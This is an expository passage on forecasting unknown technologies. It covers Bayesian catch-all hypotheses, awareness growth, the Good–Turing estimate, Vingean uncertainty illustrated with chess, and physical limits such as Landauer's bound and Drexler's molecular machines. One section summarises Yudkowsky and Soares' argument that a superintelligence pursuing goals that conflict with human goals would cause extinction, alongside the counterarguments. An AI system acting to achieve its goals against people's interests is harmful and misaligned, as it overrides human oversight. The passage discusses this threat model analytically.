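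P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁) P(H₁) / [P(E | H₁) P(H₁) + P(E | H₂) P(H₂) + P(E | C) P(C)]

The troublesome term is P(E | C), the probability of the evidence if "something else" is true. Take the oddity in Mercury's orbit that Urbain Le Verrier tried to explain. Suppose an astronomer gives 0.4 to an unseen planet, 0.4 to a cloud of dust near the Sun and 0.2 to something else. A new measurement of the orbit then comes in, which had a probability of 0.5 if there is a planet and 0.25 if there is dust. But how probable was it if the explanation is something else? General relativity, the true explanation, predicts the orbit very accurately. "Something else" also includes countless theories that predict the wrong orbit, and the astronomer has not thought of any of them. The answer could lie anywhere between these two extremes:

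| Explanation | Before the measurement | After, if P(E \| C) = 0 | After, if P(E \| C) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen planet | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| Dust | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Something else | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

The planet is twice as probable as the dust in both of the last two columns, so the astronomer can still compare the listed explanations. However, the probability that the explanation is something else could be anything from 0 to 0.4.

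In *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), the philosopher de Canson traces this objection through several decades of work. Wesley Salmon complained in 1990 of the catch-all's "utter intractability" and proposed leaving it out and comparing only the hypotheses that people had formulated. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn suggested in 2016 giving it an indefinite probability or none. These proposals suit a scientist who is choosing between two theories, but they don't help someone who wants to know whether an undescribed technology will arrive, because that person is asking for the probability of the catch-all.

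### Letting the list grow

Another approach is to include no entry for the unknown in the list of possibilities, and to add new possibilities as they come to mind. Coming to consider a possibility for the first time is called awareness growth. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two forms of it, using the example of a tenant who is thinking of buying a flat.

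Suppose a tenant has wondered only whether the landlord will raise the rent, then realises that the landlord might sell the place. The tenant adds this possibility to the list, and because it is inconsistent with the old ones, the tenant's awareness has grown by expansion. Next the tenant realises that interest rates might rise, which would make a mortgage more expensive. Each possibility on the list now splits in two, one with higher interest rates and one without, so the tenant's awareness has grown by refinement.

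Karni and Vierø's method of constructing lists produces both forms. Each possibility specifies one outcome for every available action. Suppose a king can send ships west or south, and each voyage will either reach India or fail. There are 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. If someone thinks of a third outcome, such as finding an unknown continent, there are 3 × 3 = 9. This is an expansion, because the original four remain and five new ones are added. If someone instead thinks of a third route, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. This is a refinement, because each of the original four splits in two according to how the third voyage ends.

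Karni and Vierø give Columbus's discovery of the New World as an example of a new outcome. Their examples of new actions include the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which led to a new way to produce electricity and explosions, both of which people could already produce by other means.

### Keeping the old ratios

When a new possibility joins the list, its probability has to come from somewhere. Karni and Vierø's rule, called reverse Bayesianism, takes it from the old possibilities in proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose the shipbuilder reads Roger Bacon's letter about ships that need no rowers, and gives a probability of 0.2 to some kind of machine. This leaves 0.8 to share between sails and oars:

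- Sails: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- Oars: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

Sails remain one and a half times as probable as oars. The name comes from the fact that conditionalisation would undo the change. If the builder later ruled out machines, dividing the probabilities of sails and oars by 0.8 would return them to 0.6 and 0.4.

The rule gives no way to choose the 0.2. A builder more impressed by Bacon could give the machine 0.5, and sails and oars would fall to 0.3 and 0.2. The original version also assumes that a discovery leaves every old possibility open. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended it to discoveries that eliminate some of them.

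The rule can also give the wrong answer. Steele and Stefánsson discuss an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, in which someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to the lion. Then you become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Suppose you give Stonehenge a probability of 0.1:

| Result | Before | Keeping the ratio of heads to lion | Keeping the coin fair |
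|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Lion | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Stonehenge | Not considered | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column is right, because a different picture on the tails side does not make heads less likely. The rule would have worked if you had first applied it to heads and tails, whose ratio stays the same, and then divided tails into two pictures. So the rule's answer can depend on how someone describes the list. De Canson reports that several philosophers have reached this conclusion.

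Other counterexamples are harder to fix by changing the description. Before Einstein, physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. When they heard of special relativity, a theory they had never considered, they became more confident that the speed does not depend on the observer's motion. The new possibility changed the ratio between the probabilities of two old ones because it was relevant to them.

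A defender of the rule could say that the growth in awareness kept the ratios the same, and that an ordinary change of mind followed. Steele and Stefánsson reject this reply because nothing would explain the second step, as the physicists had made no new observation after the first. They conclude that no general rule says how beliefs should change when awareness grows, and that ratios stay the same only when the new possibility has no bearing on the comparison. This is a serious restriction for technology, since a new idea often changes what people think of the old ones.

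### Learning when to expect surprises

All these rules apply after someone has thought of the new possibility, but a forecaster needs a probability before then. Steele and Stefánsson argue that assigning one that early is sometimes reasonable, because people can predict that they will become aware of something without predicting what it will be. For example, someone might go to a film festival hoping to discover a new genre.

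In their view, people learn from experience that unfamiliar or very complex situations tend to produce surprises. Radical technological change is a prime example because it is both. When scientists first sent information between computers the size of small houses in the late 1960s, most people could not foresee pocket computers with access to nearly everything humanity knows. Early industrialists did not suspect that their factories and engines would eventually change the climate. A person who knows several such cases has reason to expect that the next major technology will also have effects nobody has thought of.

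Steele and Stefánsson represent this expectation with what they call a subjective catch-all, which covers only the possibilities that a person suspects they have left out. They think this idea makes sense but "all the other ways the world might be" does not, because nobody can survey every possibility to say what remains.

They also propose a condition on its probability. Suppose someone deciding whether to go to the beach gives 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some kind of weather they have not thought of, which happens to be mist. If they expected to give it 0.3 once they knew what it was, they should give it 0.3 now. They may think the number will change, as long as the possible changes balance out. For instance, they might think they are equally likely to end up at 0.3 or 0.1, which average 0.2.

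This is the law of iterated expectations, which Nassim Nicholas Taleb applied to the invention of the wheel. A Stone Age thinker with no estimate to revise could not use the law, but a catch-all gives them one. Steele and Stefánsson add that anyone who breaks the condition can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. They make an exception for people who expect their judgement to change in other ways too, for example because they are about to take a mind-altering drug.

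The condition requires only consistency. A person who gave the unknown weather a probability of 0.02, and expected to keep giving it 0.02 on average, would also satisfy it.

### Whether everyone needs a catch-all

Steele and Stefánsson give a catch-all only to people who suspect that their list of possibilities is incomplete. For everyone else, the probabilities of the possibilities they have thought of must add up to 1. De Canson, in *On Algebra Relativisation*, objects that this makes such people absurdly confident. Someone who can name only two kinds of film, comedies and thrillers, would have to be certain that tonight's film is one or the other, and should be willing to bet their life on it. De Canson thinks the bet would be reasonable for someone who believes that there can't be a third genre, but not for someone who has merely failed to think of one.

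Steele and Stefánsson could answer that being offered the bet would make most people wonder about other genres, so these people would have a catch-all before deciding. This reply works for real conversations, but it does not settle what a theory should imply about a person just before they form the catch-all.

De Canson defends orthodox Bayesianism, which holds that the full range of possibilities stays fixed regardless of what anyone has thought of. Anyone with an opinion about whether it will rain also has one about whether it will not. Likewise, anyone with an opinion about "sails or oars" has one about "neither sails nor oars", which is a catch-all. The catch-all makes the list of possibilities complete from the start, so awareness growth is always refinement, dividing existing possibilities rather than adding new ones. A shipbuilder who starts with 0.48 for sails, 0.32 for oars and 0.2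 for something else, and then thinks of engines, can divide the 0.2 into 0.15 for engines and 0.05 for anything else.

Defenders of the orthodox view still have to explain where the 0.2 comes from. De Canson argues that people can know a good deal about a possibility without being able to say what it is. Suppose someone who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, and novels and poetry are the only genres you know. You have good reason to think that the book is something else. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories scientists have abandoned may reasonably expect the true theory to be one that nobody has formulated. De Canson adds that hypotheses on the list can be just as difficult. Someone with no training in physics may know two theories only by name.

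These examples show that a catch-all can have a sensible initial probability, but they do less to answer the objection about later evidence. We can sometimes say what "something else" predicts. If neither a planet nor dust explains Mercury's orbit, astronomers who search for the planet will probably not find one. But the physicist who expects an unknown theory to be true still cannot say what it predicts for the next measurement of the orbit. De Canson mentions that a range of probabilities might sometimes suit a catch-all better than a single number. In the Mercury example, that range would run from 0 to 0.4, which avoids false precision but is not very informative.

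The two sides differ less when forecasting technology than they do in theory. Anyone who asks about inventions that nobody can describe already suspects that the list of possibilities is incomplete, so both sides would let that person add a catch-all. Both also use past surprises to judge how probable the catch-all is, so the next step is to count those surprises.

### Counting the kinds seen once

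In *Incompletely Known Sample Spaces*, Smithson (2019) found very few guidelines for forming beliefs about an incomplete list of outcomes, and looked for ideas in the methods biologists use to estimate species diversity. A naturalist in a new region cannot list all the animals that live there, but the animals already seen give some idea of how many kinds are missing. There are probably many more to find if nearly every sighting is of a different species, but not if the same few keep turning up.

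According to Zabell, Alan Turing seems to have been the first to realise how much information such repetitions contain. He was breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, with I. J. Good as his statistical assistant. After the war Good published a series of papers on the subject, including one in which Good and Toulmin studied how many new species a larger sample would contain. The best-known result is the Good–Turing estimate:

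chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of observations

In a hypothetical example, a historian lists 40 major inventions and sorts them by the physical principle each relies on. Twelve principles appear only once, and eight others account for the remaining 28 inventions. The chance that the next major invention will rely on a principle not on the list is about 12/40, or 0.30.

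To see why kinds seen once matter, suppose the historian picks one of the 40 inventions at random and tries to predict it from the other 39. Its principle will be missing from the others only if it is one of the 12 that appear once, so the chance of a surprise is 12 in 40. If the next invention resembles a random choice from the same list, the chance of a surprise should be about the same.

Zabell explains how it can make sense to give probability to what no one has thought of. Someone who has never heard of pandas cannot give a probability to seeing one, but they can give a probability to the next animal being of a new kind, or of the same kind as the first animal they saw. These predictions concern only the pattern of repetitions, so the kinds don't need names. The mathematics requires that the order of observations not affect their probability. For example, seeing one kind twice and then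 a new one must be as probable as seeing one kind once and then another kind twice.

This assumption alone does not settle the answer. In 1838 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule that reserves some probability for new kinds, and Zabell describes it with an urn from which someone draws balls at random. At first the urn holds only a black ball. After each draw, the person puts the ball back and adds another, of a new colour if the drawn ball was black and of the same colour otherwise. After 40 draws there are 41 balls, one of them black, so the chance that the next draw adds a new colour is 1/41, or about 0.024.

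This is less than a tenth of the Good–Turing answer, because De Morgan's rule depends only on the number of draws, not on how many colours have appeared exactly once. A more general version gives the black ball a weight θ, so the chance of a new kind is θ/(40 + θ). To reach 0.30, θ would have to be about 17. Zabell shows that this family of rules follows from a natural way of representing ignorance about the kinds, so De Morgan's idea is far from arbitrary. But someone still has to choose θ, and that choice can affect the answer more than anything else in the calculation.

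### Applying the estimate to inventions

If the 0.30 were reliable, the chance that none of the next ten major inventions relies on a new principle would be 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 0.03. A forecaster could then be 97 percent sure that at least one of them would, without being able to describe it. But inventions do not fit the method's assumptions nearly as well as animals do.

The most obvious problem is deciding what counts as a kind. Bunge and Fitzpatrick, in *Estimating the Number of Species*, review methods for estimating how many species live in an area, how many dies a mint used to produce an ancient coin, and how many words an author knew. The things being counted largely determine the kinds in these cases, but a historian counting inventions has to draw the boundaries. The diesel engine and the air conditioner both depend on gases heating up when compressed, so they could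 count as one principle or two.

The estimate depends heavily on how the historian draws the categories, and the method includes no rule for choosing the correct level of detail. Suppose the historian uses only five broad headings (mechanical, thermal, chemical, electromagnetic and nuclear), and only the nuclear heading contains exactly one invention. The estimate falls to 1/40, or 0.025. If the historian instead describes each invention's principle so precisely that no two are alike, the estimate rises to 40/40, which would make a surprise certain.

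The process that produces inventions also changes over time. If all 12 of the principles seen once belonged to the earliest 20 inventions, that would suggest new principles are becoming rarer. If they all belonged to the latest 20, it would suggest the opposite. The estimate is 0.30 in both cases because it does not depend on the order of the inventions. One discovery can also lead to others, as when knowledge of the electron made electronic television and the transistor possible, whereas a naturalist who catches a butterfly does not create new species.

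A list of major inventions is also not a random sample, whereas a naturalist can at least try to record every animal that walks past. A historian who wants a varied list may include one example of each principle and leave out the tenth improvement to the steam engine, and this selection would raise the estimate. Arthur C. Clarke's table of unexpected inventions has this defect, since he chose its entries to illustrate surprise. Even with a random sample, an estimate from only 40 observations could easily be wrong by ten percentage points.

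Finally, the estimate covers how often to expect something new, but not how much it will matter. It gives the principle behind an artificial sweetener the same weight as the one behind the atomic bomb. It also covers only mechanisms, and an invention can transform society without a new one. The car changed how people live far more than most inventions based on new principles have, but counting it lowers the estimated chance of a surprise because it relies on a familiar principle.

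## Predicting an outcome without predicting the method

Vernor Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that, as a young science-fiction writer in the 1960s, he planned a story about a machine that increases intelligence. In the plot, researchers would experiment on chimpanzees before trying the machine on the human hero. His younger sister thought everything except the chimpanzee sounded dull, so he wrote about the chimpanzee and saved the human for a more important sequel. When he later tried to write something like that sequel, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it, explaining that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

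An author can call a character a genius, but the character's plans will be no cleverer than the ones the author thinks of. Authors can partly get round this, for example by spending a month on a plan that the character makes in a minute. Forecasters face the same difficulty if minds more intelligent than their own will shape the future. Vinge wrote in a 1993 paper that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future" (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2019, *Unpredictability of AI*).

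The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the difficulty using chess. In Arbital's version, anyone who could predict exactly where the IBM computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict all of Deep Blue's moves, but can predict before the game starts that it will win. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure what it will achieve.

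Yudkowsky gives an example in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you are confident that you will arrive, and you would be just as confident if your friend lived in another part of the city and took a completely different route. Astronomers predict where a planet will be by calculating its path from where it is now, whereas you predict the destination without knowing the route. Someone might similarly predict a technology's function without knowing its mechanism.

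### Beliefs about moves and beliefs about results

White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game. A beginner with no idea which one Deep Blue will choose can give each a probability of 5 percent. Deep Blue will play exactly one of the 20, so moves the beginner considers 5 percent likely happen 5 percent of the time, which means the probabilities are calibrated. The beginner can divide the probability equally among the legal moves on every later turn too, so calibration alone requires no knowledge of chess strategy.

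A player could choose its moves at random, using the probabilities the beginner assigns to Deep Blue's moves. The beginner would then have the same beliefs about either player's next move, but would expect Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose to almost anybody.

A simplified position shows how both expectations can be reasonable. Suppose one of the 20 moves wins, the other 19 lose, and the beginner cannot tell which is which. The chance of winning is a sum over the 20 moves:

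P(win) = sum of P(move) × P(win, given that the player chose that move)

- Deep Blue, which finds the winning move: 20 × 0.05 × 1 = 1
- The random player: 20 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.05

P(move) is 0.05 in both lines. The other probability differs because Deep Blue's choice is evidence that the move is good, while a random choice is not. The difference compounds over a game. If half the legal moves on each turn were good enough and one bad move lost the game, a random player would have about one chance in a trillion of surviving 40 turns.

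The difference remains even with better predictions of the moves. Suppose a strong amateur looks at 50 positions and gives a 2 percent chance in each that Deep Blue will sacrifice its queen. If the amateur is calibrated, Deep Blue will do so about once, in a position where its calculations favour the sacrifice. A player that chose moves at random with the same probabilities would also sacrifice its queen about once, but probably in one of the other 49 positions, where the sacrifice just loses the queen. The amateur should therefore suspect that a surprising move by Deep Blue is better than it looks, whereas a surprising move by the random player is probably a blunder.

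The amateur's ignorance is unusual because nothing in chess is hidden. The rules determine which moves are good, but no person or computer can work out all the consequences of the rules. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain this in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An amateur with unlimited calculating power would know which sacrifices worked, and would no longer have the same beliefs about both players' moves.

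A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* objects that coin tosses also combine unpredictable steps with a predictable result. Nobody can predict a single toss, but 1,000 tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly include between 450 and 550 heads. This combination is therefore not enough to show intelligence. The coin still differs from Deep Blue, because the prediction about the coin follows entirely from the odds of each toss. The prediction would be the same for any other fair coin, whereas replacing Deep Blue with the random player reverses the expected result.

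### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presents the limit on predicting moves as a formal result about superintelligence, meaning an AI smarter than any person. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict an intelligent system's specific actions, even if we know its final goals. His proof starts by assuming that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

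By Deutsch's argument, however, a person with enough time could carry out the same computation by hand, so the proof works only if being smart includes being fast. Even then, it shows only that people cannot predict every decision. Individual decisions can be easy to predict, as when a chess player has just one legal move. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance at predicting a system's actions.

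The proof also does not show that outcomes are unpredictable. Yampolskiy compares intelligent systems to physical processes whose results people can predict without following each atom. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these grids, the only way to find out exactly what the cells will do is to run the rules step by step, but a simpler model can still predict the large-scale pattern.

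### Conditions of the inference

Predicting success from a goal works only under certain conditions:

- The forecaster knows what the agent is trying to achieve.
- There is evidence that the agent is competent enough, including that it knows its surroundings.
- Better play exists, so that greater skill can change the result, and the agent can still reach its goal from where it starts.

Predicting the outcome requires knowing the goal, because a strong player who wants a child to win will lose as reliably as they would otherwise win. Sometimes people can infer part of a goal from the means. In an example Yampolskiy quotes from Arbital, explorers find an alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently and that the builders were highly intelligent, without knowing what the electricity was for.

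Deep Blue's record shows why evidence of competence matters. Yampolskiy writes that its developers could predict only that it would try to win, "and win it did". But *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) reports that Garry Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 before losing the rematch 3.5–2.5 in 1997. Deep Blue had the same goal in both matches. A beginner could not have predicted its moves in either, and would have been wrong in 1996 to conclude that it would beat the world champion.

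The best evidence of competence is a record of results, which people can collect without understanding the methods that produced them. TechSpot puts the rating of the chess program Stockfish at about 3653, which is 771 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. The usual formula for the weaker player's expected share of the points is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the difference in rating, so Carlsen could expect about 1 percent.

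Competence doesn't have to be perfect. As *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* points out, Stockfish misjudges some drawn positions as wins but still beats every human. But competence can depend on the circumstances. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, rated about 2100 on Lichess, played Stockfish without one of its rooks and won on the first try. The same player kept losing to LeelaQueenOdds, a program that starts without its queen.

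Unpredictable moves are not by themselves evidence of competence. Arbital notes that a program may surprise people by searching for solutions where they rarely look, yet be less capable than they are overall.

In tic-tac-toe, a novice would be wrong to infer that a vastly more intelligent opponent must win, because there is no better play than a novice can learn. The nine squares can be filled in at most 362,880 orders, so a novice can learn a few rules, such as completing a line when possible and otherwise blocking the opponent's, and never lose. The novice can predict a draw, but only by knowing the best play for both sides.

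Skill can also reach a limit in games that nobody has solved. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom grows as large as the disks, so no intelligence could plan much further ahead. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replies that expert players don't need to. They try to keep the ball where they can still control it, which gets them a good result even though they could not have predicted each bounce.

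The starting position can also make success impossible. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* describes a superintelligence playing chess with only a king and pawns against a full set of pieces. Even an inexperienced human could beat it. However, people's losses to LeelaQueenOdds show that they can overestimate how much an advantage will help them.

### Whether chess is a good model

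Yudkowsky and Soares apply the inference to AI systems acting in the real world. They write that the smarter these systems are, the harder it is to predict exactly what they will do, but the easier it is to predict that they will get what they are aiming for. In their book, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction.

The chess comparison supports only part of that argument. It suggests that a superintelligence would achieve its goals, but not what those goals would be. Chess has two players, and one can win only if the other loses. The real world could contain many AI systems with different goals, some of which might be compatible with human goals. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need separate reasons to expect a conflict, which they try to provide in the book.

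In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether performance far above human level is possible outside games. They argue that there are few real-world tasks in which human limitations matter as much as in chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

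They argue that forecasting elections, unlike playing chess, does not reward enormous amounts of calculation. Some of the error in a forecast is irreducible, meaning no forecaster could remove it using the information available. They think trained teams with simple software are already close to the minimum possible error. In a World Bank talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan gave chess as an example of a task limited by computation and medical research as one limited by knowledge. A faster mind could plan better medical trials, but it would still have to wait for the patients' results.

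Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is little reason to think they forecast as well as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability is not fixed by biology, because it includes people's tools, which can include AI. This makes their prediction harder to test, since an improvement in AI could also improve the people it is compared with.

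*AI is not normal technology* argues that events have already disproved some of the predictions about forecasting and persuasion in *AI as Normal Technology*, or soon will, and cites the history of chess to warn that the essay's argument may age badly. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* takes the other side, objecting that "the world isn't a giant chess game".

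Neither argument requires the whole world to resemble one game. Invention includes both kinds of task, since engineers can sometimes improve a wing by calculation alone, but researchers have to test a new drug on patients. Predicting an outcome from goals should therefore be more reliable for some technologies than for others. Even where it is reliable, getting the missing information could take years.

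Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. This is reasonable advice about mechanisms, but anyone who bought candles in 1760 could have predicted that people would keep looking for cheaper and brighter light.

### From one agent to a whole society

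Such a prediction treats a society somewhat like the friend driving to the airport. Could someone in the 10th century have inferred in the same way that later people would cool their houses, even though they would not have understood a sketch of an air conditioner?

The goal was clear enough, since people in hot countries wanted cool rooms and there was no reason to think their descendants would stop wanting them. People had also shown some competence. They had learned to heat rooms in winter, and builders in Egypt and Persia cooled them in summer with shafts that caught the wind. Cellars and mountain snow stayed cool in hot weather, so people could see that there was room for improvement.

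Unlike a single agent, a society has nobody steering it, and its members often want incompatible things. But it has many chances to succeed, because thousands of people can work on the same problem and others can copy the first good solution. A society also has no deadline like the passenger's departure time, so a forecast that people will "eventually" cool their houses can never be proved wrong.

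The same reasoning would have led to some false predictions. Alchemists in the 10th century wanted to turn lead into gold, and they had some reason for hope, since metalworkers could already smelt dull rock into shining metal. Cheap gold would have seemed about as likely as cool houses. Air conditioning arrived in the early twentieth century, but when physicists later made gold from other elements in nuclear reactions, the amounts were far too small and expensive to be profitable.

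Arthur C. Clarke's list of expected inventions gives a rough idea of how often people get what they have long wanted. By 1999, people had clearly achieved seven of the 16 entries: automobiles, flying machines, spaceships, steam engines, submarines, telephones and transmutation. The others include immortality, telepathy and communication with the dead. The success rate is unreliable because it depends on which entries Clarke chose, but the list shows that people can want something strongly for a long time and still not get it.

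A careful person in the 10th century could therefore have predicted that people would probably find better ways to cool their houses, but not when they would do so or how cool the rooms would be. This reasoning applies only to functions that somebody already wants, which excludes devices like the radiation badge.

That person would have needed to know more about nature to see why cool houses were a safer prediction than cheap gold. Cooling a room requires only moving heat out of it, which a machine can do if it has power. Turning lead into gold requires changing the atomic nucleus, which chemical reactions don't do. Yampolskiy quotes an example in which even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to make gold from lead with ordinary chemicals.

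## What known physics allows and forbids

People today know many laws of nature that nobody had discovered in the 10th century, and can apply them to devices they cannot yet describe. They can calculate limits that no device could exceed and show that some machines nobody has built are possible.

Cooling is a simple example of a limit. Suppose a room is at 20°C and the air outside is at 35°C. Heat does not flow from a cooler place to a hotter one by itself, so moving it outdoors takes work, and the second law of thermodynamics sets the minimum. Measured from absolute zero, the room is at 293 kelvin, and the outside air is 15 degrees hotter:

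heat removed / work done ≤ 293 / 15 ≈ 19.5

Each joule of work can therefore move at most about 19.5 joules of heat out of the room. The formula contains nothing about gases or compressors, so if the second law is correct, the limit also applies to a cooling machine that relies on an undiscovered effect.

### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed a similar limit for computers. A bit is the smallest unit of information, either 0 or 1. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible starting states become one.

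Imagine storing a bit as a single gas molecule in a box, with the left half meaning 0 and the right half meaning 1. To erase the bit without looking, someone can push a piston in from the right until the molecule must be in the left half. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work, which leaves the box as heat. If the piston moves very slowly, the work is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this gives:

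1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The same minimum applies to other kinds of memory. If one could erase a bit with less energy, an engineer could combine it with the box to make an engine that ran only on heat from the surrounding air, which the second law forbids. Some philosophers of physics object that such derivations are circular, but experiments agree with the result. In 2012 physicists measured the tiny amount of heat released by erasing one bit, and in 2016 others flipped a magnetic bit using less than one and a half times the minimum energy.

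At room temperature, one watt of power can erase at most about 3.4 × 10²⁰ bits per second. Ordinary computers in 2012 still used about a billion times the minimum energy per operation, so this limit left enormous room for improvement.

The limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy per step. The minimum also falls with temperature. A computer in the cold of deep space could benefit from this, but refrigerating one on Earth would use at least as much energy as the computer saved. In 2011 Joan Vaccaro and Stephen Barnett argued that a computer could in theory erase information by using up angular momentum, a measure of rotation, instead of energy.

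Landauer's limit also doesn't determine what a computer can achieve. A better program may solve the same problem while erasing far fewer bits, and nobody can use the limit to predict whether a machine will discover a new drug.

### Exploratory engineering

The engineer K. Eric Drexler coined the term "exploratory engineering" for working out what known physical law permits before anyone can build it. His standard example is the space rocket. In an essay quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he writes that early twentieth-century engineers lacked the metalworking skills to build large rockets, but they understood the physics of propulsion and could estimate how strong and heavy a large aluminium structure would be.

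By 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had shown that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit, although, as a book review on Fourmilab points out, he had no idea how to build its engines, fuel tanks or guidance system. The main calculation uses the rocket equation:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch / mass when the fuel is gone)

In modern figures, the exhaust of such a rocket leaves at about 4.4 kilometres per second, and reaching orbit requires about 9.3 kilometres per second of added speed, including losses to gravity and air resistance. The rocket must therefore weigh about 8.3 times as much at launch as when its fuel is gone, so fuel makes up 88 percent of its launch weight. The other 12 percent must include the engines, tanks and cargo. That is difficult but plausible with known metals, and dropping empty tanks on the way up makes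 it easier.

Drexler applied this method to machines made of molecules in *Nanosystems*, a technical book published in 1992. An appendix gives rules for the method, and Phoenix quotes them approvingly in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. Drexler rejected any device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics or need materials stronger than those physicists already knew or could describe with accepted models. He said he aimed to find "lower bounds" on performance, so he claimed only that something at least this good could exist.

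Generous safety margins make such a claim possible without exact knowledge. Suppose an engineer's estimate of a rod's strength could be wrong by a factor of two. If the design requires the rod to carry only a tenth of the load it is estimated to bear, the error doesn't matter. An engineer can choose a design that would work under any of the likely answers, and so doesn't need to find the one right answer, as a scientist predicting what nature will do must.

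The technology that eventually gets built may be quite different from the design. Charles Babbage's drawings showed that a machine could calculate at least as fast as gears can turn. This was still true after electronic computers, which he could not have described, proved far faster. Exploratory engineering can therefore set a minimum for what future technology could do, even if nobody can yet describe the best way to do it.

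Knowing that physics allows a technology doesn't tell anyone when to expect it. In Edge's *Drexler's Law*, Drexler writes that physical technology "evolves toward limits set by physical law", but reaching those limits could take a very long time. In Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson praises Drexler's *Nanosystems* and thinks little in it is likely to be very wrong. But he argues its conclusions are just as consistent with centuries of steady progress as with a sudden leap. Hanson guessed that in the 27 years after Drexler's first book, people had come 10 to 30 percent of the way to mature nanotechnology, and had one to three centuries to go.

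### The dispute over molecular machines

Drexler's best-known proposal was the molecular assembler, a device that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought this was physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents their letters debating the question.

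Smalley had first objected that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. He argued that the fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit into the available space, and that the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. An assembler would move a whole reactive molecule into place, and its atoms would stay together because they were already bonded. Ribosomes also build proteins in living cells without such fingers.

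Smalley then changed his argument. He accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but said that these work only in water and cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. He argued that if a robot arm simply pushed two molecules together in a vacuum, they would usually react in the wrong way, and he expected very few reactions to work reliably. Drexler answered that controlling the molecules' positions would prevent most unwanted reactions, since molecules that never meet cannot react. In a letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), he added that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemistry needs water.

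The physicist Richard Jones took a position between them. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he wrote that Drexler's proposals did not obviously break any physical law but would be much harder to carry out than their supporters believed. At such small scales, surfaces attract each other strongly and heat keeps every part jiggling. Jones expected this to be a particular problem for machines not kept in a very cold vacuum. He also noted that many vital components were "black boxes" that nobody had worked out. In a comment below the post, the physicist Philip Moriarty pointed out that no experiment had demonstrated any of the chemical steps Drexler described.

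In 2026, researchers placed a pair of carbon atoms at a chosen spot on a silicon surface. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) describes the three-legged tool molecule they used, which carried the carbon pair under a protective iodine cap. They removed the cap and cleared hydrogen from the chosen spot, then repeatedly brought the tool and the silicon together, a little closer each time, until the carbon pair moved across and bonded to the silicon. Images of the result matched simulations, and the researchers could repeat the procedure. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) then reported on both adding and removing atoms.

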